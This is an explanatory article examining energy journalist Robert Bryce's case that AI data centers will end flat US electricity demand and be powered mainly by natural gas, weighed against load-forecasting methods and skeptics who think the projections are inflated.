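# Robert Bryce's argument that AI data centers will drive a surge in US electricity demand

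## Robert Bryce, flat US demand and how load forecasts are made

Robert Bryce, an energy journalist based in Austin, Texas, argues that artificial intelligence has ended two decades of nearly flat US electricity demand. He thinks AI data centers will need so much power that natural gas will have to supply the growth, with nuclear reactors following later.

Bryce has written six books, beginning with *Pipe Dreams* (2002), about the fall of the energy trader Enron. The subtitle of *Power Hungry* (2010) refers to "the Real Fuels of the Future", which are natural gas and nuclear power, according to a summary of his position by the conservative website InfluenceWatch. Bryce therefore favored these fuels more than a decade before the AI boom. *A Question of Power*, a history of electricity, and the documentary *Juice: How Electricity Explains the World* both came out in 2020. Bryce now publishes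 mainly on Substack, partly behind a paywall, and keeps databases of local decisions to reject wind, solar and data center projects.

Bryce was a fellow at the Institute for Energy Research, a free-market group in Washington, from October 2007 to February 2008, and a senior fellow at the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York, from 2010 to 2019. The Manhattan Institute's *Robert Bryce* lists the senior fellowship. The dates come from Bryce's archived biography, as reported in DeSmog's profile *Robert Bryce*. DeSmog is a climate campaign website that called Bryce industry-funded in 2011.

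Lecturing is a large part of Bryce's work. Premiere Speakers' *Robert Bryce*, a booking agency's page, lists nearly 600 lectures and a keynote fee of $25,000. Bryce presented *Renewables, Hydrocarbons, & The Future Of The US Electric Grid* to Florida's municipal utilities in July 2025 and *Hydrocarbons, Nuclear, & The Future Of American Power* to fuel sellers in Las Vegas in February 2026. In June, Bryce presented *Natural Gas & The Future Of North American Energy* to Centuri, a company that builds utility lines. Audiences like these benefit if demand grows. But most of the slides cite a public source for each number, so anyone can check the figures.

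### Power, energy and a 1-gigawatt data center

Power is the rate at which a customer uses electricity. Load is the power that customers draw from the grid at a given moment, and for large customers it is usually measured in gigawatts (GW), each equal to 1,000 megawatts (MW). Energy is power multiplied by time, and annual use is usually measured in terawatt-hours (TWh).

A data center with 1 GW of capacity, the most power it can draw, would use 8.76 TWh a year if it ran at that level for all 8,760 hours. Real data centers use less, because servers are not always busy and cooling needs change with the weather. Engineers call the ratio of average load to maximum load the load factor. At a load factor of 80%, the data center would use about 7 TWh a year, a little under 0.2% of the electricity all US customers bought in 2019.

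Grid planners need to know peak demand as well as the annual total. Power plants and lines have to cover the peak, which is the highest load of the season or year, even if it lasts a single hour on an August afternoon. A data center that runs day and night adds to the peak whenever it occurs.

Comparing data centers with homes can blur the difference between peak and average demand. Bryce's slides for Centuri, which use figures from the grid operator for much of the Midwest, list peak demand as 2 kW for a home and 2 GW for a large data center, a million times as much. In an article from 2000, Bryce equated a data center of about 1 MW with 1,000 homes, or 1 kW per home, which is closer to a home's average demand.

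### The flat years

Growth used to be normal for the electricity industry. US electricity sales rose from 291 TWh in 1950 to 1,747 TWh in 1975, according to the *Monthly Energy Review* (2018) of the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics. That is more than 7% a year. Growth had ended by the mid-2000s. Sales rose 1% in fourteen years, from 3,765 TWh in 2007 to 3,806 TWh in 2021, as Ed Crooks of the consultancy Wood Mackenzie noted in *Demand growth creates new challenges for the power industry*.

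The table gives sales in TWh for the years in between. The figures up to 2015 are from EIA's *Table 2.5. Sales of Electricity to Ultimate Customers*, and the later ones are from EIA's *Electric Power Monthly* (2026). The totals include a small amount for public transportation.

| Year | Homes | Commercial | Industrial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1,375 | 1,327 | 986 | 3,695 |
| 2013 | 1,395 | 1,337 | 985 | 3,725 |
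| 2014 | 1,407 | 1,352 | 998 | 3,765 |
| 2015 | 1,404 | 1,361 | 987 | 3,759 |
| 2016 | 1,411 | 1,367 | 977 | 3,762 |
| 2017 | 1,379 | 1,353 | 984 | 3,723 |
| 2018 | 1,469 | 1,382 | 1,001 | 3,859 |
| 2019 | 1,440 | 1,361 | 1,002 | 3,811 |
| 2020 | 1,465 | 1,287 | 959 | 3,718 |

Single years are a poor guide to the trend. Electricity sales jumped by 136 TWh in 2018, and homes, whose use depends heavily on the weather, accounted for 90 TWh of that. About thirteen of the 1 GW data centers described above would use 90 TWh in a year. Sales dipped in the pandemic year 2020, so growth rates measured from that year look somewhat steep.

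The choice of first year also matters for Bryce's version of the history. His Florida slides correctly put growth at less than 1% a year from 2001 to 2024, but nearly two-thirds of the increase from 2001 sales of 3,394 TWh had happened by 2007, so the flat period was shorter than two decades. The flat trend was also a national average. In the part of Texas that the state's main grid operator serves, annual use grew by 3.1% a year between 2014 and 2024.

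Electricity use did not keep up with growth in the population and the economy. EIA's *After more than a decade of little change* (2025) gives two reasons. One is efficiency. A new refrigerator or lamp does the same job with less power, so each replacement offsets part of the demand from a new household. The other is the shift from manufacturing to services, which tend to need less electricity. Factories' electricity purchases stayed near 1,000 TWh (see table) while the rest of the economy grew.

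Koomey shows in *Our latest summary and graphs about US energy, electricity, and GDP* that electricity use tracked economic output almost exactly from the 1970s until the mid-1990s, then stopped tracking it. This change came before sales went flat, so it is hard to attribute the flat years to the 2008 recession alone.

US data centers' power demand grew by 24% between 2005 and 2010 and then stayed under 2% of national consumption through 2015, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026). Worldwide, internet traffic rose 17-fold from 2010 to 2020 while data centers' energy use rose 10%, according to slides from Carnegie Mellon University. The research foundation EPRINC attributes the slow growth in energy use to faster processors, fiber-optic cable and solid-state drives.

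Bryce had warned about data centers at the start of this period, reporting in a 2000 article that Seattle's utility expected a handful of them to raise its average daily demand by nearly 25% within two years. He recalled the article in *The EPA's Emissions Rule Will Strangle AI In The Crib*, a Substack post from May 2024, where he conceded that increasingly efficient computers had since muted such worries but insisted that this time the concern is justified. He may be right, but a forecaster in 2000 who had simply extended the growth of data centers would have been badly wrong.

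### From a developer's request to a published peak

A load forecast is a utility's or grid operator's projection of future demand. Traditional forecasts start from people and weather, and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid serving most of the state, still builds its base forecast this way. ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025) describes the method. For each of eight weather zones, ERCOT projects the number of homes, businesses and industrial sites from housing, population and employment. It then models how load in each hour depends on those numbers, the temperature and the calendar. Finally, it models each future year under the actual weather of every year from 2008 to 2024 and averages the seventeen summer peaks to estimate the peak in normal, rather than extreme, weather.

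This method works for suburbs but not for a customer that uses as much electricity as a city, because trends in a county's population or payrolls can't be used to predict its arrival. Grid operators therefore add such customers, known as large loads, to their forecasts project by project. In Texas, a large load is one of at least 75 MW, the size at which a customer needs its own grid study.

Suppose a developer wants to open the 1 GW data center in July 2027. The developer first asks a utility for a connection, stating the project's size and starting date. The project then joins the interconnection queue, the list of projects that have asked to connect. Many of these will never be built, and at this stage the request is little more than an expression of interest.

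Next the utility has to say how serious the project is. ERCOT accepts two classes of large load when it collects the figures. A "contract" load has a signed agreement and a financial commitment behind it. An "officer letter" load has only a utility officer's written statement that the request is viable.

ERCOT can include projects without a signed connection agreement in its forecast because of a law the Texas legislature passed in 2023. Before then, ERCOT could count only customers that had signed one, The Texas Tribune (2025) reported. The law let it also count projects that a utility thought likely to connect. One good argument for this is that a transmission line can take longer to build than the data center it serves, so a planner who waits for signatures may start too late. But the forecast now includes projects based on a utility's opinion rather than a customer's financial commitment,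 and a developer can file the same project in several places. ERCOT's projections rose sharply after the law passed. Part of that rise comes from the broader rules on what counts, so forecasts from before and after 2023 are not directly comparable.

ERCOT does not take the utilities' figures at face value. It makes three corrections, all drawn from recent experience:

- It delays every start by 180 days, the average slippage among projects due in 2022 to 2024. The example data center moves from July to late December 2027 and misses that summer's peak altogether.
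- It cuts data centers, other than cryptocurrency mines, to 49.8% of the power requested. That was the average peak draw at sites due in the same three years.
- It cuts officer-letter projects again, to 55.4%, the share of those due in 2024 that had actually started up.

So the 1 GW request enters the forecast as 498 MW if the developer has signed, and as about 276 MW if not.

These discounts are an improvement on adding up requests, but they are based on a short record. A data center that opened in 2024 may still have been installing servers when ERCOT measured it, in which case 49.8% is too low for the long run. ERCOT also makes no deduction for signed projects that fall through, which could make its forecast too high. It plans to update the factors as more projects start.

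The last step is addition:

Net forecast = base forecast + electric vehicles + flexible loads + adjusted contracts + adjusted officer letters − rooftop solar

ERCOT had about 3,700 MW of flexible loads, which are customers that respond quickly to prices, and it assumes that they run at half power during the summer peak. It publishes one forecast that discounts the utilities' large-load figures and another that uses them as submitted, so a headline about "ERCOT's forecast" may refer to either.

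PJM, the largest US grid operator, serves all or part of 13 states from the mid-Atlantic to the Midwest, and Washington, D.C. It too starts from an economic forecast and adds the large loads that its utilities report. It tests near-term projects one at a time rather than relying on a percentage, according to *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts*, a commentary from R Street, a free-market think tank. PJM counts a new large load in the next three years only if the project shows some activity or financial commitment. Otherwise, PJM moves the project's starting date beyond that window.

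The first forecast after PJM introduced the check lowered the projected summer peak for 2027–28 by 4,400 MW from the previous year's forecast, which R Street takes as a sign that the check works. The check did remove load from the near term, but PJM postpones uncommitted projects rather than deleting them, so the check is of little use for predicting how many will exist in 2032.

### Who uses the forecasts and who pays for mistakes

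Utilities use load forecasts to decide which plants and lines to build, regulators use them to judge whether those projects are worth the money, and lenders use them to decide whether to finance them. In PJM the forecast also directly affects prices. Every year PJM holds a capacity auction, in which it pays power plants for a promise to be available. It buys enough capacity to cover the projected peak plus a margin, so it buys more when the forecast is higher.

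PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day to $269.92 for 2025–26 and $329.17 for 2026–27, according to Willkie's *Beyond Baseload* (2026), a law firm's review of the gas-fired power business. For a household that draws 2 kilowatts at the system's peak, that is an increase from about $21 a year to about $240, if the supplier passes on the full cost. R Street blames the increase on forecast demand. If some of that demand never arrives, PJM customers will have paid to keep plants available for it.

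An inflated forecast raises customers' bills more slowly where the utility owns its power plants. Rivera Rivota and colleagues explain that state regulators let such a utility recover its operating costs and earn a return on its plants and lines. If the allowed return is, say, 10%, a $1 billion gas plant adds $100 million to what the utility may collect in the plant's first year, before fuel and other costs. If the data center that justified the plant goes elsewhere, the other customers keep paying for it unless the regulator rules that the spending was imprudent. The utility's shareholders therefore stand to gain more from a generous forecast than from a cautious one.

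Texas has no capacity auction, and private investors own most of the power plants there, so investors bear more of the risk of building too many. Taxpayers bear some of it too, through a $10 billion state fund that lends money for new gas plants.

Customers can end up paying even when the data center does arrive. Duke University's *Unpacking President Trump's Directive* cites an estimate by the Union of Concerned Scientists that in 2024 customers in seven eastern and midwestern states faced $4.3 billion in costs for transmission lines to data centers. It also cites research by the consultancy E3 that complicates the general claim that data centers raise rates. Several states have responded with special tariffs that assign more of the cost to data centers.

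A forecast that is too low causes harm faster, through price spikes and, at worst, rolling blackouts. EIA's *Fossil generation could rise with faster-than-expected growth in data center power demand* (2026) models a case in which demand in the main data center regions grows 50% faster than expected, with no extra power plants. In that case, wholesale prices in 2027 are 4% higher in PJM and 79% higher in ERCOT, which can import little power when it runs short because its grid has few connections to its neighbors.

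## Bryce's case for a surge met by gas and then nuclear power

Bryce had already made much of his current argument in the May 2024 post, where he attacked a new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule on carbon dioxide from power plants. The rule required coal plants meant to stay open for the long term, and new gas plants meant to run at more than 40% of capacity on average, to capture 90% of their emissions by 2032. Bryce called this a de facto ban on new gas plants because he did not think carbon capture would be ready in time. That overstates the rule's effect, since a gas plant that ran less often could still open without capture equipment, though it would be of little use to a data center that runs day and night.

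Bryce also had to explain why the worry he had reported in 2000, which efficient computers then eased, was justified this time. His answer was that "the key difference is Joe Biden's EPA". This is a reason to expect a shortage of supply, but it has no bearing on demand, because a rule against power plants does not increase data centers' need for electricity or stop chips from becoming more efficient. If the rule had worked as Bryce feared, data centers would have used less power, since they cannot open without a supply.

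The prediction about the rule has not been tested. The Supreme Court declined to suspend the rule in October 2024, and in June 2025 the EPA, by then under President Trump, proposed repealing it. By August 2025 Bryce was blaming the "power crunch" on how fast tech companies were building, so his argument no longer depended on the EPA rule, though it did depend on evidence about demand.

### The evidence for a surge

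Some of that evidence is the electricity use of the tech companies themselves. Microsoft used 23.6 TWh in 2023, three times as much as in 2018. Amazon does not publish its use, but Bryce put it at roughly 57 TWh a year, more than Greece uses. The Amazon number is weak because it matches the amount Amazon expected its renewable energy projects to generate once they were all running, which is different from what its buildings consumed.

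Google's record is the most useful because it covers fourteen years. Bryce's *Natural Gas & The Future Of North American Energy* (2026), the slide deck for Centuri, shows Google's electricity use doubling from 15.1 TWh in 2020 to 32.2 TWh in 2024. The same chart starts at 2.6 TWh in 2011, so Google's use grew by about 22% a year from 2011 to 2020, while national demand was flat, and by about 21% a year from 2020 to 2024. The growth rate hardly changed, but it now applies to a much bigger number. Google added 6.9 TWh in 2024 alone, about what a 1 GW data center uses in a year. All three companies' figures are worldwide totals, so only part of the growth fell on the US grid.

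For the national picture Bryce relies on forecasts. Bryce (2025), in *Big Tech Is Scorching The Electric Grid*, cited three:

- The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research organization, estimated that AI was using about 5 GW and could reach 50 GW by 2030.
- PJM projected that data centers would add 30 GW to its peak by 2030, a forecast it has since revised.
- Wood Mackenzie estimated that data centers used about 6% of US electricity in 2024 and could use 13% by 2030.

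These numbers overlap, so they can't be added together, but two of them can be compared. If all other customers used the same amount in 2030 as in 2024, a rise in data centers' share from 6% to 13% would increase national consumption by about 8%. EPRI's extra 45 GW, at a load factor of 80%, would use 315 TWh a year, which is also about 8% of the electricity sold in 2021. So if either forecast is roughly right, US electricity demand will grow again after its flat period, even without electric cars or new factories. The agreement gives the forecasts only limited support, though, because both organizations were describing what could happen and may have started from similar lists of projects.

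Bryce's best evidence came later and is a count of data centers under construction rather than a forecast. Bryce (2026), in *Top 10 Reasons Why Communities Are Fighting Data Centers*, reported that the data firm Aterio had counted 769 in the US, with a combined capacity of 58 GW. That is already more than EPRI's figure of 50 GW for 2030, although Aterio counts all data centers and EPRI counts only AI.

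On a slide for Centuri, Bryce compares the 58 GW with Pennsylvania, which has 49 GW of power plant capacity and 13 million people. The comparison gives a fair idea of scale, because running all these data centers at full capacity at once would take more than Pennsylvania's entire fleet. But it doesn't show that they will use more electricity than Pennsylvanians do, because Pennsylvania's plants also export a lot of power to other states. It also doesn't show how much power the data centers will draw, or when. If they drew 49.8% of their capacity at the peak, as ERCOT found at recently opened sites in Texas, they would add about 29 GW. Construction on this scale still makes flat demand unlikely.

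Bryce does not appear to cite an ERCOT load forecast in any free text. The Centuri slides cite ERCOT only as a source for a map of data centers. His case therefore does not depend on the Texas projections, which are among the most disputed.

### Why gas

In the May 2024 post, Bryce arrives at gas by ruling out the alternatives. He argues that wind and solar cannot supply power around the clock and need a great deal of land and new transmission lines. He writes that coal is "out of the question" and that new reactors are years away from being permitted and built. That leaves gas, which is dispatchable, meaning operators can turn a plant up or down as needed.

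In 2011, Bryce wrote a report giving ten reasons why gas would be the fuel of the future. Bryce (2025) revisited it in *It's A Gas* and added data centers to the case. The original forecast has some support, since by his account gas supplied 35% of the growth in the world's energy use after 2011, more than any other source.

The elimination works best for a data center that has to run on a single source of power. A grid combines sources, and US developers are now adding mostly solar, storage and wind. S&P Global (2026) projected that the country would add about 51 GW of solar, 26 GW of storage and 13 GW of wind in 2026, against a net 1.7 GW of gas. Solar plants typically average about a quarter of their capacity and wind farms about a third, so the solar and wind added in 2026 should generate around 150 TWh a year, enough for more than twenty 1 GW data centers.

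However, not all of it would come when the data centers need it. Batteries can move solar power from the afternoon to the evening, but most hold only a few hours' output and would be little help in a dark, windless week in January. Bryce is right about those hours, but they are a reason to have gas plants available, not evidence that gas will generate nearly all the electricity.

The US also already has a large gas fleet. Bryce cites the consultancy Thunder Said Energy, which put it at more than 400 GW, running at about 40% of capacity on average. Raising that average to 50% would yield another 350 TWh a year, as much as 50 GW of data centers would use at an 80% load factor. Thunder Said warned that low utilization does not mean spare capacity, and Bryce adds that the plants may be in the wrong places. Many of them also already run hard on the hottest afternoons. The US could therefore burn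 much more gas for AI without building many plants, but it could not meet a much higher peak in demand that way.

### How much gas

The usual measure of gas flow is billion cubic feet per day (Bcf/d). US production in 2024 was 107 Bcf/d, according to Bryce's slides.

At a load factor of 80%, EPRI's 50 GW of data centers would draw 40 GW on average, or 960,000 megawatt-hours a day. An efficient gas plant burns about 7 million Btu (British thermal units, a measure of heat) per megawatt-hour, so supplying all of this power with gas would take 6.7 trillion Btu a day. At about 1,037 Btu per cubic foot, that is roughly 6.5 Bcf/d of gas, or 6% of US production.

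The same arithmetic can be run in reverse to test the estimates Bryce collected in 2024. The last column gives the data center capacity each estimate implies if gas supplies all the power.

| Forecaster | Extra gas, Bcf/d | By | Implied data centers, GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tudor, Pickering, Holt (investment bank) | 2.7 in the base case, up to 8.5 | 2030 | 21 to 65 |
| Morningstar analyst | 7 to 16 | 2030 | 54 to 123 |
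| Rich Kinder (chairman of the pipeline company Kinder Morgan) | 7 to 10 | not given | 54 to 77 |
| Enverus (consultancy) | 4.2 | 2035 | 32 |

The highest estimate is about six times the lowest. Morningstar's estimate of 16 Bcf/d would require about 123 GW of new data centers, more than twice the capacity Aterio found under construction two years later. Kinder's business benefits if gas demand grows, so his range also deserves some caution.

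In the International Energy Agency projection that Bryce uses, gas plants generate nearly two-thirds of the electricity for US data centers by 2035. Two-thirds of 6.5 Bcf/d is about 4.3 Bcf/d, close to the Enverus estimate. In The Market House's *For the Record*, an interview from mid-2026, Bryce said that "nearly all" of AI's power would come from gas, with some wind and solar and a few batteries, but the agency's projection does not support that.

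The increase in gas-fired generation looks modest in the short run. EIA expects it to grow by 1.7% from 2025 to 2027, or by 7.3% if demand is higher, according to *How AI's Power Appetite Is Opening a New Market for Natural Gas* in JPT, a petroleum engineers' magazine. Gas plants produce about 40% of US electricity, so those increases amount to 0.7% and 2.9% of the national total.

Gas is attractive partly because it is cheap. Bryce told The Market House that in parts of West Texas, where gas comes up as a byproduct of oil, sellers had at times paid customers $5 per million Btu to take it. The US benchmark price was $3.06 in May 2026, when buyers in Europe and Asia were paying more than $17 because of the war in Iran.

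But Bryce does not expect gas to stay this cheap. In *The Era Of Super Cheap Natural Gas Is Ending*, Bryce (2025) reported predictions that AI and exports of liquefied gas would raise US gas demand by about 25% by 2030. Based on 2024 production, that increase would be about 27 Bcf/d, so AI would account for only a quarter of it even if AI used an extra 6.5 Bcf/d. Bryce told The Market House that gas prices of $4 or $5 were possible. Each extra dollar adds about $7 to the fuel cost of a megawatt-hour. Big Tech could easily pay that, but households that heat with gas would pay more too.

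### Gas plants on paper and under construction

Developers have responded to the boom by planning many new gas plants. Martos (2026), an analyst at Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that favors clean energy, counted 378 GW of gas-fired capacity in development in the US in mid-2026, 50% more than six months earlier. Half of it, 189 GW, would directly power data centers. Texas had 122 GW of the total. If developers built everything, the US gas fleet would grow by about two-thirds, at a cost of more than $647 billion.

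Much less gas capacity is under construction, 52 GW in all, including 16.9 GW for data centers. Even if all the dedicated gas plants now being built open, they will cover less than a third of the 58 GW of data centers that Aterio counts as under construction. The rest will have to rely on the grid, on plants that nobody has started building, or on drawing much less power than their stated maximum.

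Michael Thomas of the market research firm Cleanview told Axios for *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026) that about 30% of proposed US gas plants have historically reached operation. At that rate, the 378 GW proposed would add about 11 GW a year over a decade, only slightly above the average for 2005 to 2024. Thomas expects a rate of 20% to 25% this time because so many of the plants depend on uncertain data centers.

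Even 20% would be about 76 GW, more than EPRI's 50 GW for AI. So the failure rate alone doesn't defeat Bryce's argument, but the schedule might. Gas turbine orders reached 51 GW in 2025, the most since 2000, according to S&P Global's *Data center loads drive gas turbine orders to highest level since 2000* (2026), and manufacturers have backlogs of several years. Martos found that more than half of the projects for data centers had not named a manufacturer and nearly a quarter had no starting year.

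Some developers are avoiding the wait by using reciprocating engines, which work like very large truck engines and are quicker to make and install. The engine capacity planned for data centers more than tripled to 45 GW in six months. These engines burn more fuel per megawatt-hour than the efficient plants in the worked example. At 9 million Btu per megawatt-hour, the 50 GW of data centers would need 8.3 Bcf/d of gas instead of 6.5.

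Oil and gas companies are also moving into the power business, which Bryce takes as a sign that the demand is real. The pipeline company Tallgrass announced in May 2026 that it had secured its first two turbines, about 1,150 MW, for a power hub in Wyoming. JPT reports that Chevron plans up to 4 GW of plants that would supply data centers directly, outside the grid, starting in 2027.

### Nuclear power later

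Bryce calls the long-term plan "N2N", short for natural gas to nuclear. He puts gas first because it is cheap and abundant and the pipelines and storage already exist. Nuclear follows because reactors need very little land, help stabilize the grid and protect customers from swings in fuel prices. N2N is more an order of preference than a forecast, since the slides give no date or amount for the shift.

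One of Bryce's June 2026 slides is titled "Nuclear Won't Power AI Anytime Soon". China was building 37.7 GW of reactors in April 2026, half of the world total, and Bryce asks on the slide where the US and Canada are. He counts 42 US companies working on small reactors, but designs alone don't supply electricity. He lists the federal regulator, opposition groups, political risk and fuel as obstacles. Imports made up 99% of the uranium oxide used in US nuclear fuel in 2023.

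The Trump administration wants to quadruple nuclear capacity from roughly 100 GW to 400 GW by 2050, with ten large reactors under construction by 2030, according to Rhodium Group, a research firm. That would require adding about 12 GW a year for 25 years. Bryce called the goal unlikely in Schweitzer Drive's *New Nuclear*, a podcast from an electrical equipment maker. So for the years that the load forecasts cover, Bryce is arguing for gas.

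### The costs and the backlash

In the August 2025 post, Bryce criticized the tech companies, arguing that their rush to build was driving up the prices of generators, transformers and other equipment, and that consumers were "getting stuck with the bill". He quoted PJM's independent market monitor, which had warned of a "massive wealth transfer" from customers to Big Tech and wanted data centers to bring their own power plants. In the Market House interview, he worried about small rural cooperatives, which have to buy transformers in the same market as five companies worth $16.5 trillion.

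By May 2026 Bryce was less sure about data centers' effect on bills. Several studies had by then found that data centers had not raised rates, including one that the Data Center Coalition commissioned from the consultancy E3. Bryce wrote that the studies "may be accurate" but might not matter, because the public believes otherwise. E3 found no evidence that other customers had paid data centers' costs in the past, but that does not rule out their doing so in future if the build-out is as large as Bryce expects.

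Public anger at data centers is now one of Bryce's main subjects. Bryce (2025) launched the Data Center Rejection Database in *The Data Center Backlash Is Global*. It lists 9 US rejections or restrictions in 2024, 49 in 2025 and 101 in the first five months of 2026. The reasons include noise, water, property values, electricity prices and distrust of Big Tech. Bryce (2026) wrote in *AI Rejected* that he had never seen anything like the backlash in 16 years of covering land-use fights.

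The trend is probably real, but the counts are imprecise. When the database launched in December 2025, Bryce had found "more than two dozen" US cases, and the total for 2025 alone later rose to 49. He and his colleagues must have found many of those later, so some of the increase over time may come from better searching. The database also mixes refusals of single projects with temporary bans, such as a nine-month halt in Tulsa, and a list of decisions cannot be converted into gigawatts. On the other hand, Bryce (2026) pointed out in *How anti-data center activists are taking on Big Tech* that it leaves out projects that developers withdraw under pressure.

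A separate tally by the research group Data Center Watch does not show the same steady climb. The group counted 75 projects worth $130 billion blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026), and 45 worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

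In *The AI Backlash Comes to Texas*, Bryce described how Governor Greg Abbott went from celebrating Google's $40 billion plan for Texas to calling for a ban on data centers in rural neighborhoods. In November 2026, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures to restrict data centers, and only one town sided with the data centers, according to news reports quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

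Bryce still expects the build-out to continue. In May 2026 he compared the 89 rejections so far that year with the 769 data centers under construction, and added that opposition grows along with the number of projects. The comparison may understate the backlash, because projects under construction generally got their permits before the anger peaked, while a rejection today blocks a data center that might have opened in 2028 or later.

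Local approval does not guarantee that a data center will be built either. In May 2026 the commissioners of Box Elder County, Utah, unanimously approved Stratos, a campus of up to 9 GW, while hundreds of residents protested. The campus could use more than twice as much electricity as the whole state does now, but Bryce noted that it had no tenants.

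## The skeptics' case that the projections are inflated

Skeptics dispute the forecasts Bryce relies on, though none appears to have answered him by name. Most accept that data centers are pushing up electricity demand but think the forecasts are too high. A smaller group, whose best-known member is the energy analyst Amory Lovins, doubts that AI has caused much growth at all.

John Wilson of the consultancy Grid Strategies is in the first group, although his own firm compiles the forecasts. Its *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) adds up the forecasts that utilities and grid operators submit to federal regulators. In 2022 they expected the national summer peak to grow by 24 GW in five years. By 2025 they expected it to grow by 166 GW, with about 90 GW of that from data centers. Wilson told Latitude Media, an energy news outlet, that the data center number was about 25 GW too high,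 which still leaves about 65 GW by 2030. Bryce's figure from EPRI was 50 GW, though for AI alone, so someone could accept Wilson's whole correction and still agree with Bryce that a surge is coming.

### The internet forecast of 1999

In 1999 the US coal industry claimed that information technology would need half of the country's electricity by 2020, and that the economy therefore needed far more coal plants. Lovins (2025) tells the story as a warning in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. Top officials believed the claim, and companies built hundreds of power plants that nobody needed. Actual demand was less than a tenth of the forecast. In *AI*, a later opinion article, Lovins and Locke put the permanent losses at $120 billion and say another $80 billion was spent long before there was a use for it.

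Jonathan Koomey, who has studied the electricity use of computers for decades, was on the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory team that debunked the claim. (A podcast summary from Latitude Media gives the deadline as "within a decade" rather than 2020.) Koomey draws a milder lesson than Lovins. In *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts*, Koomey (2026) warns of a well-documented habit of overestimating information technology's effect on energy use, and asks regulators to examine the assumptions behind each forecast.

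The internet forecast wasn't the only cause of the overbuilding, because many states were opening their power markets to private builders at the same time. An older case, in the Pacific Northwest, shows more directly how a bad load forecast hurts customers. Demand there had grown by 7% a year for two decades, and planners assumed that growth would continue. The region's public power agency started five nuclear plants, finished one, and in 1983 defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds. Some customers are still paying for the reactors that never ran, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*.

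Bryce responds to this history by arguing that this time is different, and his case is stronger on scale than on the EPA. A typical data center used to draw 5 to 10 MW, and 200 MW is now ordinary. A repeat of the 1999 error is also nearly impossible, because a tenth of EPRI's 50 GW forecast is 5 GW, the amount EPRI thought AI was already using when it made the forecast.

Whether efficiency gains will reduce demand is harder to settle. The energy needed for each computation is falling fast. Google reported that the median prompt to its Gemini model took 33 times less energy than a year earlier. But a data center's total electricity use falls only if the amount of computing grows by a smaller factor than the energy per computation shrinks. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* argues that computing will grow by more, citing the economist William Stanley Jevons, who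 noticed in 1865 that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal by making new uses worthwhile.

Koomey rejects the Jevons effect as a general rule. Energy is only one of the costs of computing, so reducing that cost doesn't necessarily prompt enough new use to cancel the saving. Data centers' electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, then the industry focused on efficiency, and growth slowed. The objection is fair, but Koomey also concedes that AI developers have so far put all their efficiency gains into bigger models, and electricity use has gone up.

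### One project, several requests

A developer who wants one data center has good reason to ask several utilities for power. The building takes two or three years, the grid connection may take longer, and the developer can't easily tell in advance which utility will be quickest. Requests are also cheap to make. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) quotes a former Texas utility commissioner who said that in these conditions "you'll buy queue positions all day long". A former Google engineering director estimated that there were five to ten times as many requests as data centers being built.

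Discounting requests, as ERCOT does, may still leave forecasts too high. Suppose a developer files the same 1 GW project with four utilities, and each counts half of it because many requests fail. Their forecasts would together include 2 GW, twice what the developer will build. Each utility should have counted a quarter, but it couldn't have known that without seeing the other three utilities' requests, and no public national list of requests exists. Public interest groups have complained that PJM cannot check for duplicates even between utilities in its own territory, and one of PJM's managers has said that companies "are pitching the same data centers in different locations".

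The best evidence that cheap requests inflate the queue comes from Ohio. In 2025 the utility AEP Ohio began requiring larger financial commitments from data centers, and the requests in its queue fell from 30 GW to 13 GW. The remaining 13 GW is still a very large amount for one utility, and it comes from developers who accepted the stricter terms.

Other utilities require less, or don't disclose what they require. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast* (2025), a letter to PJM's board from the state agency that represents utility customers, reviews them. Dominion, which serves Northern Virginia, uses three successive agreements, each more binding than the last, but its long-range request to PJM exceeded what its final contracts would support. PPL, in Pennsylvania, reported contractual commitments but described them only in general terms.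 ComEd, in Illinois, was still waiting for regulators to rule on its data center tariff.

Duplicate filings don't affect the 58 GW of data centers that Aterio counted under construction, because a developer will build a project only once even if it files it four times.

### Checking the totals against money and chips

The Maryland office also added up the new load that PJM's utilities had requested for the 2026 forecast and got 60 GW by 2030, or 37% of PJM's 2025 peak. The Department of Energy had estimated 50 GW of data center growth for the whole country, with about 15 GW of it in PJM. National forecasts have risen since then, but if PJM's utilities were right, even Wilson's 65 GW would leave only 5 GW for the rest of the country, including Texas, Georgia and Arizona.

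The office then compared the requests with the money available. A 1 GW data center costs about $30 billion, so the 32 GW requested for 2028 would cost nearly $1 trillion, or over $300 billion a year for three years. The largest AI companies were on track to spend $325 billion across the US in 2025. The letter cites a forecast that worldwide AI spending will triple between 2025 and 2029. Even if US spending grew at that rate, PJM's region, which has about a fifth of the US population, would need more than half of it from 2026 to 2028. The objection holds up well, but it applies to the utilities' original requests, before PJM had reviewed them.

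The letter is less convincing on AI itself. It cites the lukewarm reception of OpenAI's GPT-5 as a sign that technical progress had slowed, but models have improved greatly since.

London Economics International similarly checked demand forecasts against the supply of AI chips. Forecasts covering 77% of the US power sector implied 57 GW of new data center demand from 2025 to 2030. The firm estimated that all the AI chips the world's factories could make in those years would draw 63 GW, assuming that output grew by 10.7% a year. To meet the forecasts, US data centers would need 90% of the world's new chips, but the country now buys less than half of them.

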